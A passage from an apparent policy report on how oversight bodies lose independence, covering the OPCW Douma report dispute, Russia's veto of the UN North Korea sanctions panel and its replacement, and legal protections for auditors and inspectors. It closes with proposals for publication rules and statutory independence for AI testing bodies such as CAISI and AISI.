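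Whelan's most serious complaint is that the final report left out the opinion of German military toxicologists, whom he and two colleagues had consulted in June 2018. According to leaked documents, the toxicologists thought that chlorine did not fit the victims' rapid collapse and profuse foaming at the mouth, and raised the possibility of a staged attack. The report did not mention the meeting either. During Whelan's later legal case, the OPCW acknowledged that information from toxicologists "was not included in the Final Report". Maté presents this as an admission of concealment, but the OPCW admitted only the omission.

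The omission still needs explaining. The mission told readers that it had consulted toxicologists, but not that some of them had apparently rejected its main theory. It didn't have to print every conversation, and it may have received better advice later, but it could have summarised their view without naming them and said why it had reached a different one.

Whelan wrote to Arias in March and April 2019. Arias replied in June, reminding him of his duty of secrecy. Whelan (2026) quotes an email, which the OPCW later submitted to the tribunal, in which Arias's chief of cabinet told two staff members that the director-general's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The chief of cabinet had represented France at the OPCW when France joined the airstrikes. That made him a poor choice to decide whether a complaint about the Douma report should reach Arias, though it is not evidence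 that he interfered.

### The inquiry into the leaks

Arias ordered an inquiry in July 2019. His deputy, Odette Melono, led it with two outside investigators, who interviewed 29 people. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan set conditions that the OPCW rejected.

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) accused both men of deliberate and serious breaches. Henderson had contacted companies about an engineering study without permission and, when told to stop, had recruited university professors, who believed they were working for the OPCW. He gave them a USB drive of highly protected documents. Whelan had kept discussing confidential material with staff after he left in August 2018. The investigators could not establish who had leaked Henderson's paper.

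Arias told member states that the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". He had some grounds for this, because the mission did most of its analysis in the seven months after both men had stopped working on it. But this doesn't answer the complaint about the toxicologists, whom Whelan had met while he was still on the mission. The inquiry did not examine that complaint. It dealt with confidentiality, as did its remedies, which were more training, annual declarations by staff and a review of the secrecy rules.

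Whelan challenged his punishment, a censure and a ban on future employment, before the same tribunal that had heard Bustani's case. In late 2025 it ruled that the OPCW had denied him due process, much the same fault it had found in its 2003 ruling on Bustani. The commentator Almassian, who supports Whelan, writes that the judges found he had not been properly told of the charges and that they set aside the disciplinary decisions of 2020 and 2022. They awarded him €20,000 in damages; he had originally sought €350,000. The judges did not rule on what happened in Douma, though some of his supporters said the decision vindicated his views on it.

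### The 2023 report and what the evidence supports

In January 2023, after two years' work, the Investigation and Identification Team found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had carried out the attack. It had taken off from Dumayr airbase under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite government unit. Arias said it left between 19:10 and 19:40 and dropped the cylinders soon afterwards (UN News, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack*). Some residents were sheltering from the bombing in the basement. Others knew that chlorine is heavier than air and went upstairs, towards the cylinder releasing it.

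This account helps explain why so many people died in one building. The team also tested rival explanations, which critics had accused the earlier mission of failing to do. It considered whether rebels had planted the cylinders and the bodies, and whether the gas had come from a nearby rebel warehouse, but could not substantiate either, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. Syria and Russia did not cooperate.

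The team's toxicologist judged the symptoms "overall, consistent" with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that this expert considered only selected witness accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos of the dead. If he is right, no one has fully answered the Germans' doubts in public, and they concern the weakest point in the official account. Whelan also argues that some of the chlorinated chemicals in the samples were no more common than they are in nature. That weakens one piece of evidence for chlorine but has little bearing on the cylinders or the helicopter.

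Staging is much harder to believe. Someone would have had to put two heavy cylinders into damaged buildings and fill one of the buildings with the bodies of people who had died some other way. The dissenters have not shown how those people died, and Maté himself calls the deaths unexplained. The evidence best supports a chlorine attack from a government helicopter, by a standard of proof well below a criminal court's.

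Better evidence may yet appear. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and by spring 2026 its successor had given the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* reports that in July 2026 the Executive Council restored the membership rights Syria had lost in 2021.

### No public place for a minority view

In May 2019 the OPCW published written replies to technical objections from Syria and Russia. It does not appear to have published any procedure for its own inspectors to record disagreement, so a hostile government could get a public answer more easily than a member of the mission could.

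Without such a procedure, outsiders can't tell ordinary editing from suppression. Managers cut a draft from more than 100 pages to 34, either because the analysis was unfinished or because they disliked its likely conclusions. The published report would look the same in either case. The International AI Safety Report has a simple remedy, since its rules let a dissenter put a differing view in a footnote or an appendix. If the Douma report had included a page on the German toxicologists' views and another on Henderson's calculations, each with the mission's reply, other scientists could have judged the disputes themselves.

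Keeping the inspectors' disagreement private did not stop Russia from using it. In January 2020 Russia arranged a meeting of Security Council members at which Henderson described serious misgivings within the team, according to the United Nations (2020). By then the leaked papers had more appeal because the OPCW had tried to keep them secret. Publishing dissent has risks too, since inspectors sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong, and Russia would certainly have quoted any minority view as proof that the attack was fake.

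## The UN panel on North Korea: edited reports and a veto

From 2009 to 2024, a UN Panel of Experts reported on who was breaking the sanctions against North Korea. It often traced violations to Russia or China, which as members of the Security Council could each block a report's publication, and they did so several times. In March 2024, while the panel was investigating suspected North Korean arms shipments to Russia, Russia closed it down with a veto.

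### Eight experts and 15 governments

The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them in nine more resolutions up to 2017. Each country enforces the sanctions itself, so after the second test, in 2009, the Council created the panel to report which countries were not doing so. The Secretary-General appointed the panel's eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In practice, governments nominated them. One expert came from each of the Council's five permanent members, one from Japan, one from South Korea and one from another country.

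A report went through roughly four stages.

1. The experts gathered satellite images, shipping records and whatever intelligence governments chose to share, and asked the countries and companies involved for an explanation.
2. They agreed a text among themselves.
3. They sent it to the 1718 Committee, named after the first sanctions resolution, where diplomats from all 15 Council members decide by consensus.
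4. The report then went to the Council, which published it only if none of the 15 objected.

The IAEA's governors can refer a country to the Security Council by majority vote, but a single government could block a report by the panel, even if the experts had accused that government.

The panel's mandate was just as fragile. Unlike the sanctions, which had no end date, it expired every spring unless the Council renewed it. Renewal took nine votes and no veto, so a permanent member could end the panel on its own by voting against renewal once.

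### The reports that China blocked

China was the first to object. In 2010 it held up a report on suspected North Korean nuclear and missile dealings with Syria, Iran and Myanmar for about six months. In May 2011 it blocked the next report. The experts had written that North Korea and Iran appeared to be exchanging missile technology through a third country, which diplomats told reporters was China.

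The panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, according to *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) by the MSMT, a team of governments that later took over the panel's work. The 20 do not include the 2011 report or the 2018 midterm report.

### The altered report of 2018

At the end of August 2018 Russia blocked the midterm report because it disputed the finding that North Korea had exceeded that year's limit on oil imports, a diplomat told RFE/RL. The experts then amended the report, removing some references to Russians accused of breaking the sanctions, and diplomats said Russia had pressed for the changes, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

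Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, accused the panel of "caving to Russian pressure" (Lederer, 2018, *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report*). She demanded the original report. Her Russian counterpart, Vassily Nebenzia, replied in the Security Council that the experts had ignored Russia's view, so "we insisted on having our position reflected in the document" (Euronews, 2018). Russia denied the American accusations and complained that the panel had become politicised.

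Nebenzia's answer comes close to confirming the pressure. An accused government should have a chance to reply, and a good report adds that reply to the text. In this case, references to Russians were removed instead. Those references may have rested on poor evidence, but outsiders can't check because neither version has been officially released. Haley wasn't neutral either. The United States had given the experts evidence of Russian violations, according to Besheer (2018), in *US*, so she was partly defending her own government's material.

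The panel's chair did not immediately respond to reporters, and it isn't clear why the experts gave way. They may have thought a report with gaps was better than none, which is a reasonable view when one country can block its release. If so, they miscalculated, because the United States used the consensus rule to block the amended version, as Russia had done with the original.

The American refusal to allow publication is defensible, since publishing the report would have rewarded Russia for its objections, but it also withheld the parts nobody disputed. In climate science, governments approve the summary of a report line by line. That process has faults, but the full report is still public, so anyone can see what governments cut from the summary.

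Leaks made some of the blocked findings public. Reporters had seen the midterm report in early August, before Russia blocked it, and Haley's statement quoted its passage on "a massive increase in illicit ship-to-ship transfers of petroleum products". Journalists also obtained the report that China was blocking in 2011. But a news story gives the most striking findings and leaves out most of the ship names, photographs and correspondence that would let a reader check them, and that a bank needs when deciding whether to finance a cargo.

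### The negotiations of 2024

When the panel's mandate came up for renewal in 2024, China and Russia asked for changes. *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), a briefing from the research group Security Council Report, describes what each wanted.

China proposed dropping the midterm report and requiring the 1718 Committee to endorse the panel's reports before the Council received them. The committee works by consensus, so the endorsement requirement would have let any member block a report at an earlier, more private stage. Russia wanted the sanctions themselves to expire every year unless the Council renewed them.

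The United States, which was drafting the resolution, rejected most of this but made some concessions to save the panel. Under the final text, the midterm report, one of the panel's two yearly reports, would be confidential, and other UN members would get only a spoken briefing. The text also offered a review of the sanctions by April 2025. South Korea had asked for a line confirming that the panel could report on particular incidents, because some panel members doubted that it could write about missile launches. After China and Russia objected, the drafters asked the panel only to keep the committee "informed" of breaches.

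It wasn't enough. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

### Russia's and China's case

Russia told the Council that the panel had stopped doing its job and that the sanctions no longer reflected reality, placed a heavy burden on ordinary North Koreans and had failed to achieve their aims. China also wanted an annual review, and since 2021 it had been promoting a resolution to ease the sanctions on humanitarian grounds. At a Council meeting in April 2026, its ambassador pointed out that the resolutions contain "reversibility clauses" allowing the Council to adjust them (The Dong-Ilbo, *Moscow, Beijing back Pyongyang at UN sanctions meeting*, 2026). At the same meeting, Russia's Nebenzia repeated that the panel had spread "biased" information (Swissinfo, *EEUU acusa en ONU a Rusia y China de permitir violaciones*).

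The complaint about open-ended sanctions has some merit. Lifting them takes a new resolution, which the United States can veto no matter how long they have failed to work, and North Korea has kept its weapons through all ten resolutions. But with an annual expiry date, Russia or China could have ended the sanctions alone by vetoing their renewal.

In any case, this argument is about the sanctions themselves, which Russia's veto did not change. Russia had voted for them, and they still bind every UN member. The veto ended only the panel that reported on whether countries were obeying them.

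The charge of bias is harder to dismiss, because the panel depended on intelligence from governments, and the governments with the best satellites and the most interest in North Korea were the United States and its allies. But the panel also had a Russian and a Chinese expert who could challenge that evidence, and closing the panel removed that check as well.

### Arms for the war in Ukraine

Russia had a more immediate reason to want the panel gone. According to the MSMT report, North Korea began supplying Russia with munitions for the war in Ukraine in September 2023. The panel started to investigate these suspected transfers and included its findings in its last report, in March 2024.

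On the day of the veto, the United States, France, Japan, South Korea and Britain called it an attempt to "silence independent, objective investigations" (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN (2024)). Russian diplomat Dmitry Polyansky dismissed such claims as "unfounded insinuations", according to PBS's *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea*.

All five of Russia's accusers supported Ukraine, but the timing supports their explanation. Russia had turned against tougher sanctions well before the arms deliveries, joining China in vetoing new ones in May 2022, yet it still voted to renew the panel in March 2023. By then it had long complained about bias and open-ended sanctions. The most obvious change over the following year was that the experts had begun to look into Russia's own arms purchases.

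The panel's mandate expired on 30 April 2024. That month three of its experts went to Ukraine to examine the remains of a missile that had hit Kharkiv in January. They reported to the 1718 Committee that it was a North Korean Hwasong-11 and that its transfer broke the arms embargo. Reuters made the finding public. A year later the governments that had replaced the panel were still citing "the press" for it, although three of them are permanent members of the Security Council and so sit on the committee that received the report.

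### Eleven governments take over

In October 2024, eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT): the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It had published three reports by the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Subject | Main claims |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May 2025 | Military cooperation with Russia | At least 100 ballistic missiles and up to 9 million rounds of ammunition sent to Russia in 2024; more than 11,000 troops |
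| 22 October 2025 | Hacking and remote IT workers | Cryptocurrency theft, fraudulent IT work and espionage |
| 16 September 2026 | Workers abroad | 35,600 to 101,280 workers in at least 17 countries, earning the state $450–800 million in 2025 |

The team's advantage was clear in its first report. Russia could not delay the report or remove names from it, and the 11 governments directly accused Russia of breaking resolutions it had voted for. In April 2025, a month before the report came out, Russia and North Korea had both acknowledged the deployment of North Korean troops, so one of the governments' main claims was no longer in dispute.

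The evidence for other claims is harder to assess because the report repeatedly attributes them to an unnamed "MSMT participating state". One such state supplied the figure of 9 million rounds for 2024. The report also gives an estimate of 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025 from the Open Source Centre, a research group that used public information. The centre's figure may be lower because it counted fewer types of ammunition, although it covered a longer period. The report was honest to print both numbers, but it gives readers no way to choose between them.

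Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, examined missile remains in Ukraine and found Korean characters on some parts. One component bore the number 113, which may stand for the year 2024 in North Korea's calendar. If so, the missile reached the battlefield within months of leaving the factory.

The team took more care over procedure for MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), warning 35 countries in advance and printing any replies that contained something new and substantive. This allowed the accused countries to respond but not to edit the findings, which is roughly what the panel needed in 2018. The team also admitted that it could not independently verify everything it took from the media. The upper end of its estimate of the number of workers is almost three times the lower end. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report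 as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) reported only the upper end, as "around 100,000".

### What the new team lacks

Most of those workers are in China and Russia, neither of which belongs to the team. The panel was never free of politics, but its reports carried the names of experts from both countries. All 11 of the team's members are Western countries or American allies in Asia and the Pacific, and they seem unlikely to investigate one another's companies vigorously.

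The team also has no mandate from the Security Council, which had urged every country to cooperate with the panel. The United Nations (2025) catalogued the team's first report as an annex to a letter from the 11 governments, and any member state can use such a letter to put its views before the Council. North Korea called the team a "bogus group" without legality, according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*, and Russia also considers it illegitimate. The 11 governments themselves don't regard the team as an adequate substitute for the panel. In the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, they asked the Council to restore the panel with the same strength and structure as before.

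The arrangement also leaves the findings more exposed to political capture by the team's own members. The panel's experts were a step removed from the governments that had nominated them, but now governments supply the evidence and publish the conclusions. The Dong-A Ilbo notes that Donald Trump has called North Korea a nuclear state and raised the possibility of easing sanctions. If he wanted a deal with Kim Jong Un, his officials could share less intelligence, and outsiders would not notice what was missing. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the team's third report came almost 11 months after its second, while the panel in its later years usually produced two a year.

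Governments have acted on the team's work where they can do so alone. In October 2026 its members and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean hacking and overseas labour, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Sanctions that bind every country still have to go through the 1718 Committee. In December 2025 the United States asked the committee to blacklist seven ships suspected of carrying North Korean coal and iron, but it had not agreed by the end of April 2026. In August the committee had no chair because Council members could not agree on how to share out chair positions (Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026)).

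### The same veto over Iran

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the renewal of another panel, meant to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that this panel had existed for a year without members. The Secretary-General had proposed names, but the Council never approved them. The American delegate, Jennifer Locetta, said that appointments to the panels on Yemen and the Central African Republic had also been delayed or refused. Blocking appointments attracts less attention than a veto because it requires no public vote.

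Russia had a better legal argument over Iran than over North Korea. It maintains that Britain, France and Germany had no right to restore the Iran sanctions in 2025, which would mean experts had nothing to monitor. It could not argue this about North Korea, because it accepts that it voted for those sanctions.

One possibility after the veto was for France, Germany, Britain and the United States to form a monitoring team modelled on the one for North Korea. The team could publish whatever it liked, but the United States had been at war with Iran since February.

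## Protections for appointments, access and publication

Russia could close the UN panel on North Korea with one vote because the Security Council had to keep renewing it. Most protections for oversight bodies are meant to prevent such one-sided control by taking decisions, such as who leads the body or when it reports, away from the government it might embarrass. Public auditors have the longest experience with these protections.

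### The auditors' model

Nearly every country's national audit office belongs to the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI). In the Lima Declaration of 1977, its members agreed that auditors can be objective only if they are independent of the bodies they audit, and that a country's constitution should guarantee that independence. The Mexico Declaration of 2007 sets out eight principles, including security of tenure for the head of the office, unrestricted access to information, control over the office's own money and staff, and freedom to decide what its reports contain and when to publish them. The Lima Declaration lets auditors weigh the need for secrecy against the benefits of disclosure, whereas at an AI testing institute the institute's superiors usually make that decision.

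The declarations are not binding, but Britain's National Audit Office comes close to meeting them. The prime minister nominates the head of the office with the agreement of the chair of the public accounts committee, who is by convention an opposition MP, and the House of Commons must approve the choice. The head serves a single ten-year term, and so has no reason to seek anyone's favour in the hope of reappointment. Only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove the head early. A commission of MPs, rather than the Treasury, examines the office's budget.

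Even constitutional protection can fail to keep an auditor in office. In July 2020 Ghana's president ordered the auditor-general, Daniel Domelevo, to take his accumulated leave. The Supreme Court ruled the order unconstitutional in 2023, about two years after the government had made him retire.

### The inspectors general

Removal for cause means a government may dismiss an official early only for listed faults, such as neglect of duty. Without this rule, a fixed term gives an official little assurance of serving it in full. The tribunal that ruled on José Bustani's dismissal from the chemical weapons inspectorate accepted this reasoning.

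American inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal departments, have weaker protection. The president may remove them for any reason but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a specific explanation for each dismissal. Congress tightened the explanation requirement in 2022, after Trump removed several inspectors general in his first term.

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general through a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Their departments immediately cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Storch v. Hegseth*, the lawsuit that eight of them filed. Congress had received no notice. The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for the notice and the reasons for the dismissals,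 and CBS News reported that they had still received no response when the court ruled that September.

Judge Ana Reyes thought it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law (Law & Crime, *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law*), but she refused to reinstate the dismissed inspectors. To win reinstatement, they had to show harm that money could not repair. The law guaranteed them only 30 days' notice, so if she reinstated them, Trump could notify Congress, put them on leave the same day and lawfully dismiss them a month later. Government Executive (2025) quotes her calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach".

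By then Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies. Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled on the president's power to remove officials. In July 2026, eighteen months after the dismissals, the two sides were still preparing their next arguments and the inspectors had won nothing. A duty to explain a dismissal evidently deters only a president who cares about being found to have broken the law. The director of the Pentagon's test office has much the same protection.

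### Trump v. Slaughter

The case Reyes was waiting for concerned a stronger protection. Since 1914, the law had allowed a president to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Trump dismissed commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025. She was told only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

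On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six to three and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to restrict such removals. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise part of it must answer to him and be removable at will. In its view, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out the law against private parties, for example by issuing regulations or suing companies.

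The three dissenters replied that the Constitution doesn't mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. On the same day, the Court had upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", and the dissenters asked why the Reserve should be an exception.

The ruling leaves it unclear whether Congress can protect CAISI's director from dismissal. The centre orders nobody to do anything, so it might not be exercising executive power at all under the Court's definition. Earlier cases had allowed protection for expert commissions with little executive power, but the majority overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent, and CAISI is not a commission. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who answer to a department head rather than directly to the president,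 and CAISI's director may be one. Judges might uphold a fixed term for the director, but they would be less likely to do so if Congress also gave the centre power to license auditors or compel developers to hand over models. Congress may therefore be unable to create an AI regulator inside the executive branch that is both powerful and independent.

Lawmakers could instead put AI testers under Congress. The Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, is already part of the legislative branch, and by statute only Congress can remove its head. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so such a body could test and report but not regulate. It would also depend on Congress for money, and in 1995 Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment by refusing to fund it.

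### Legal and actual independence

Political scientists have tried to measure whether legal protections make regulators independent in practice. The best-known early study, *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992), scored the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was much more closely related to how often the bank's governor was replaced, presumably because governments ignored the law when it suited them.

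Research on regulators is less consistent. Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) compared 16 agencies in Western Europe and found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?* (2013) used a larger sample and found that stronger legal protection did make agencies more independent.

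*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016), a study of over 700 senior appointments in 16 Western European countries, found that the more independent an agency was by law, the more likely its leaders were to have ties to a governing party. This makes sense because a minister who can't instruct or dismiss a regulator has more reason to choose a friendly one.

These studies mostly measure turnover, party ties or reputation, and none measures whether an agency withheld findings. They also cover bodies with real powers and a legal basis, which most AI institutes lack. But they suggest that protecting a director's tenure without changing who appoints the director could entrench a loyalist.

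### Shared appointments and separate budgets

Requiring a second authority to approve appointments can stop a government from installing a loyalist. The Congressional Research Service points out that, after *Slaughter*, Congress can still require Senate approval for agency heads and can extend the requirement to more junior officers. But governments can avoid seeking approval by leaving a post to an acting head, as they have done at both CAISI and the Pentagon's test office. Approval also doesn't prevent a later dismissal.

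The Research Service describes two other options for bodies run by several members. Congress could set a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a decision, or require a supermajority. On a five-member commission with three members from the president's party, a decision requiring four votes would need at least one from outside that party. Since Slaughter, however, a president can probably dismiss members from outside the party too.

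Both rules are also risky for an oversight body because they make inaction easier. The UN panel on Iran had no members for a year because the Security Council never approved any. If a testing commission needed four votes out of five to publish a report, two members could block it. It would be better to require four votes to withhold a report.

Budgets are harder to protect. The Pentagon's test office has a statutory right to enough staff and money, but the defence secretary still cut most of its civilian posts. Even if the US Congress authorised several years of funding for CAISI, it would still decide each year how much to provide. Fees from developers, similar to those that pay for much of American drug regulation, would reduce a government's control over the budget but increase the industry's.

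### A legal right to test models

AISI's voluntary system had gaps from the start. According to Rowe in *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, despite the promise made at Bletchley Park, and it asked the next government to name those developers.

In November 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a legal right of access to AI models. Their American AI Security Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to give the National Security Agency their most powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each model and could take 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations but could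 release a model if the government missed the deadline.

The deadline is a good idea because it prevents officials from blocking a product by doing nothing. But the bill would give the evidence to an intelligence agency, which is even less in the habit of publishing than CAISI, and a right of access helps the public only if some of the results are released.

Where access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a published report can refuse to share its next model. This hasn't clearly happened yet, but the possibility gives testers a reason to be lenient. A legal right to test would largely remove the threat, at least from developers based in the same country. Testers can also make publication easier for developers to accept by letting them check drafts for errors and printing their replies.

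### Reports to a legislature

Some bodies report directly to lawmakers, so a minister can't keep the findings entirely inside the government. When the Pentagon's test office restricted its public report in 2022, Congress still received the full version, and lawmakers' objections helped reverse the restriction.

AISI has no such duty. It gave evidence to Liam Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 13 October 2026, on a panel with senior government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). This scrutiny is useful, but a tester may hesitate to contradict the government while sitting beside its officials.

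Reporting to a legislature works best when the government's opponents control it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democratic committee chairs will then be able to subpoena CAISI's unpublished assessments, although the administration may resist. In a parliamentary system such as Britain's, the government normally has a majority, so the value of reporting to the legislature depends largely on whether committee chairs are willing to embarrass their own party.

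### Dissenters and whistleblowers

Staff need some protection when their managers hold back a finding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for "differing professional opinions". An employee submits a written objection, which is reviewed by a small panel that includes someone from a list of names the employee suggested. A senior manager then decides. The employee can appeal and ask the agency to make the documents public. Even if the employee loses, the procedure records the disagreement and the reasons for it. The inspectors who disputed the Douma report had no comparable procedure.

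Whistleblower laws protect people who take a complaint outside the normal chain of command. In the United States, the Office of Special Counsel investigates reprisals against federal employees. Its head, Hampton Dellinger, had a fixed term and protection against removal without cause when Trump dismissed him in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a judge ruled the dismissal unlawful on 1 March, partly because the special counsel needs independence from the president to do the job. An appeals court let the dismissal take effect a few days later and Dellinger dropped his case, so the legal protection did not keep him in office.

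A British tester who leaked a damaging national-security finding could be prosecuted under the Official Secrets Act, which has no public-interest defence.

### Freedom of information

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask for official documents, and let courts or an independent commissioner review a refusal. But the requester has to know or guess that a document exists. The American law also exempts classified material, trade secrets and internal deliberations, which together could cover most of an evaluation of an unreleased AI model. Britain's law has similar exemptions and another for information that officials intend to publish later.

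Protect Democracy ran into these limits when it sued to obtain the American testing framework. The process is also slow, and a finding about an AI model can lose most of its value in a few months.

### A 60-day rule, applied to the June halt

A publication rule could avoid this delay by making release the default. Suppose that Congress had passed the following rule for CAISI before 2026.

1. When the testers complete a report, the centre posts its title and completion date.
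2. Other agencies and the developer have 60 days to comment.
3. On the sixtieth day the centre publishes the report.
4. Before then, one named official may withhold specified passages because they contain classified information, would help an attacker, or reveal a trade secret.
5. The official records each decision in a public log, with the reason, the length of the passage and a date for reconsidering it.

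The fourth step addresses the objection that publication would help attackers. The official could remove a working method for making a pathogen or breaking into a power company, but would have to leave in the finding that the model's safeguards had failed. Sometimes that finding is itself dangerous until the developer has fixed the fault. Security researchers commonly give software companies about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. The official could delay publication in the same way, provided the log gave an end date for the delay.

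The June halt was reportedly meant to last while the government implemented Trump's order of 2 June. Coordination between agencies isn't one of the grounds in the rule, so a general halt would have been unlawful. The rule would still have left time for coordination, since a report completed on the day of the order would have been due on 1 August, two days before the White House announced that its testing framework was ready.

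The rule would have mattered more in the autumn, because any report completed by the end of August would have been due by 30 October, and the halt reportedly lasted into November. The list of titles would have shown whether CAISI was completing reports on American models without releasing them, while releasing those on Chinese models. The 60-day deadline would not have been demanding, since CAISI released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 nine days after the date on the document.

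The rule would not have affected Collin Burns's dismissal as director or the informal reporting line to the White House. It also would not have helped with the June decision on export controls, because a report completed that month would not have appeared until August. By then, it could have informed only the argument over whether the controls had been justified.

Officials could also have evaded the rule by telling the testers to brief them in person and write nothing down, or by leaving every report in draft. Robodebt's consultants were paid for a report but delivered slides instead. Congress could make this harder by counting the deadline from the end of testing. An official could still withhold every passage as classified, but the log would at least record who had done so.

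Rules also need a remedy for when they are broken. The Pentagon took its test reports off the public web despite a law requiring a public version, and Judge Reyes found a clear violation that she could do little about. Congress could provide that, after 60 days, anyone may request the report under freedom-of-information law, and that the government may not withhold it under the exemption for internal deliberations. Any requester could then sue, and a judge could order the report's release.

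Such a rule would probably be safer in court than a fixed term for the director. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned the general procedures Congress sets for agencies' work. An administration could still argue that the president controls what his subordinates publish as well as whether they keep their jobs.

### The American bills

Congress has mostly considered giving CAISI a legal basis and more money. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call (2026). That is at least twice what Congress provided for 2026. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted more money, but a procedural rule kept them from exceeding $20 million. The bill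 also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST.

Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate CAISI from politics. It would make the centre harder to abolish, and a director could point to duties that Congress had assigned. But legal status alone would not have prevented the June halt, because an agency established by law can still need permission to publish.

A more ambitious proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI, move it out of NIST and have it license private auditors. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the draft in June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an auditor, according to Cybersecurity Dive, though Transformer notes that they would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The auditors could give the public a second source of findings,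 but they would depend on CAISI for their licences.

For three years, the draft would also override state laws on how developers build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said this would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. Supporters want one set of rules for the whole country, which would be simpler for developers. But state officials don't answer to the president, and state laws can make information public when a federal agency is silent. Congress would give up that check while making CAISI more important.

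Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, and the new Democratic majorities will be too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

### A British regulator separate from AISI

In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in Britain's AI safety system, including the lack of any legal right to test models or power to stop an unsafe release. SCL, a British technology-law group, reports that the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a regulator separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to demand independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit a model's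 release.

This separation has advantages. Developers may be more open with testers who can't punish them, and AISI's scientists would not have to defend their findings as legal decisions. The regulator could also challenge AISI's work, if it had enough expertise of its own.

The committee also left ministers, who answer to parliament, to decide how much risk society accepts, in response to the objection that unelected experts should not make that decision. AISI would supply the evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. This follows the distinction between a finding and a policy decision, but the two are easy to confuse in practice. If ministers decided how much help with a cyberattack was acceptable only after seeing a model's results, they could choose a limit that the model happened to meet. To prevent this, they would need to publish their limits before the tests began.

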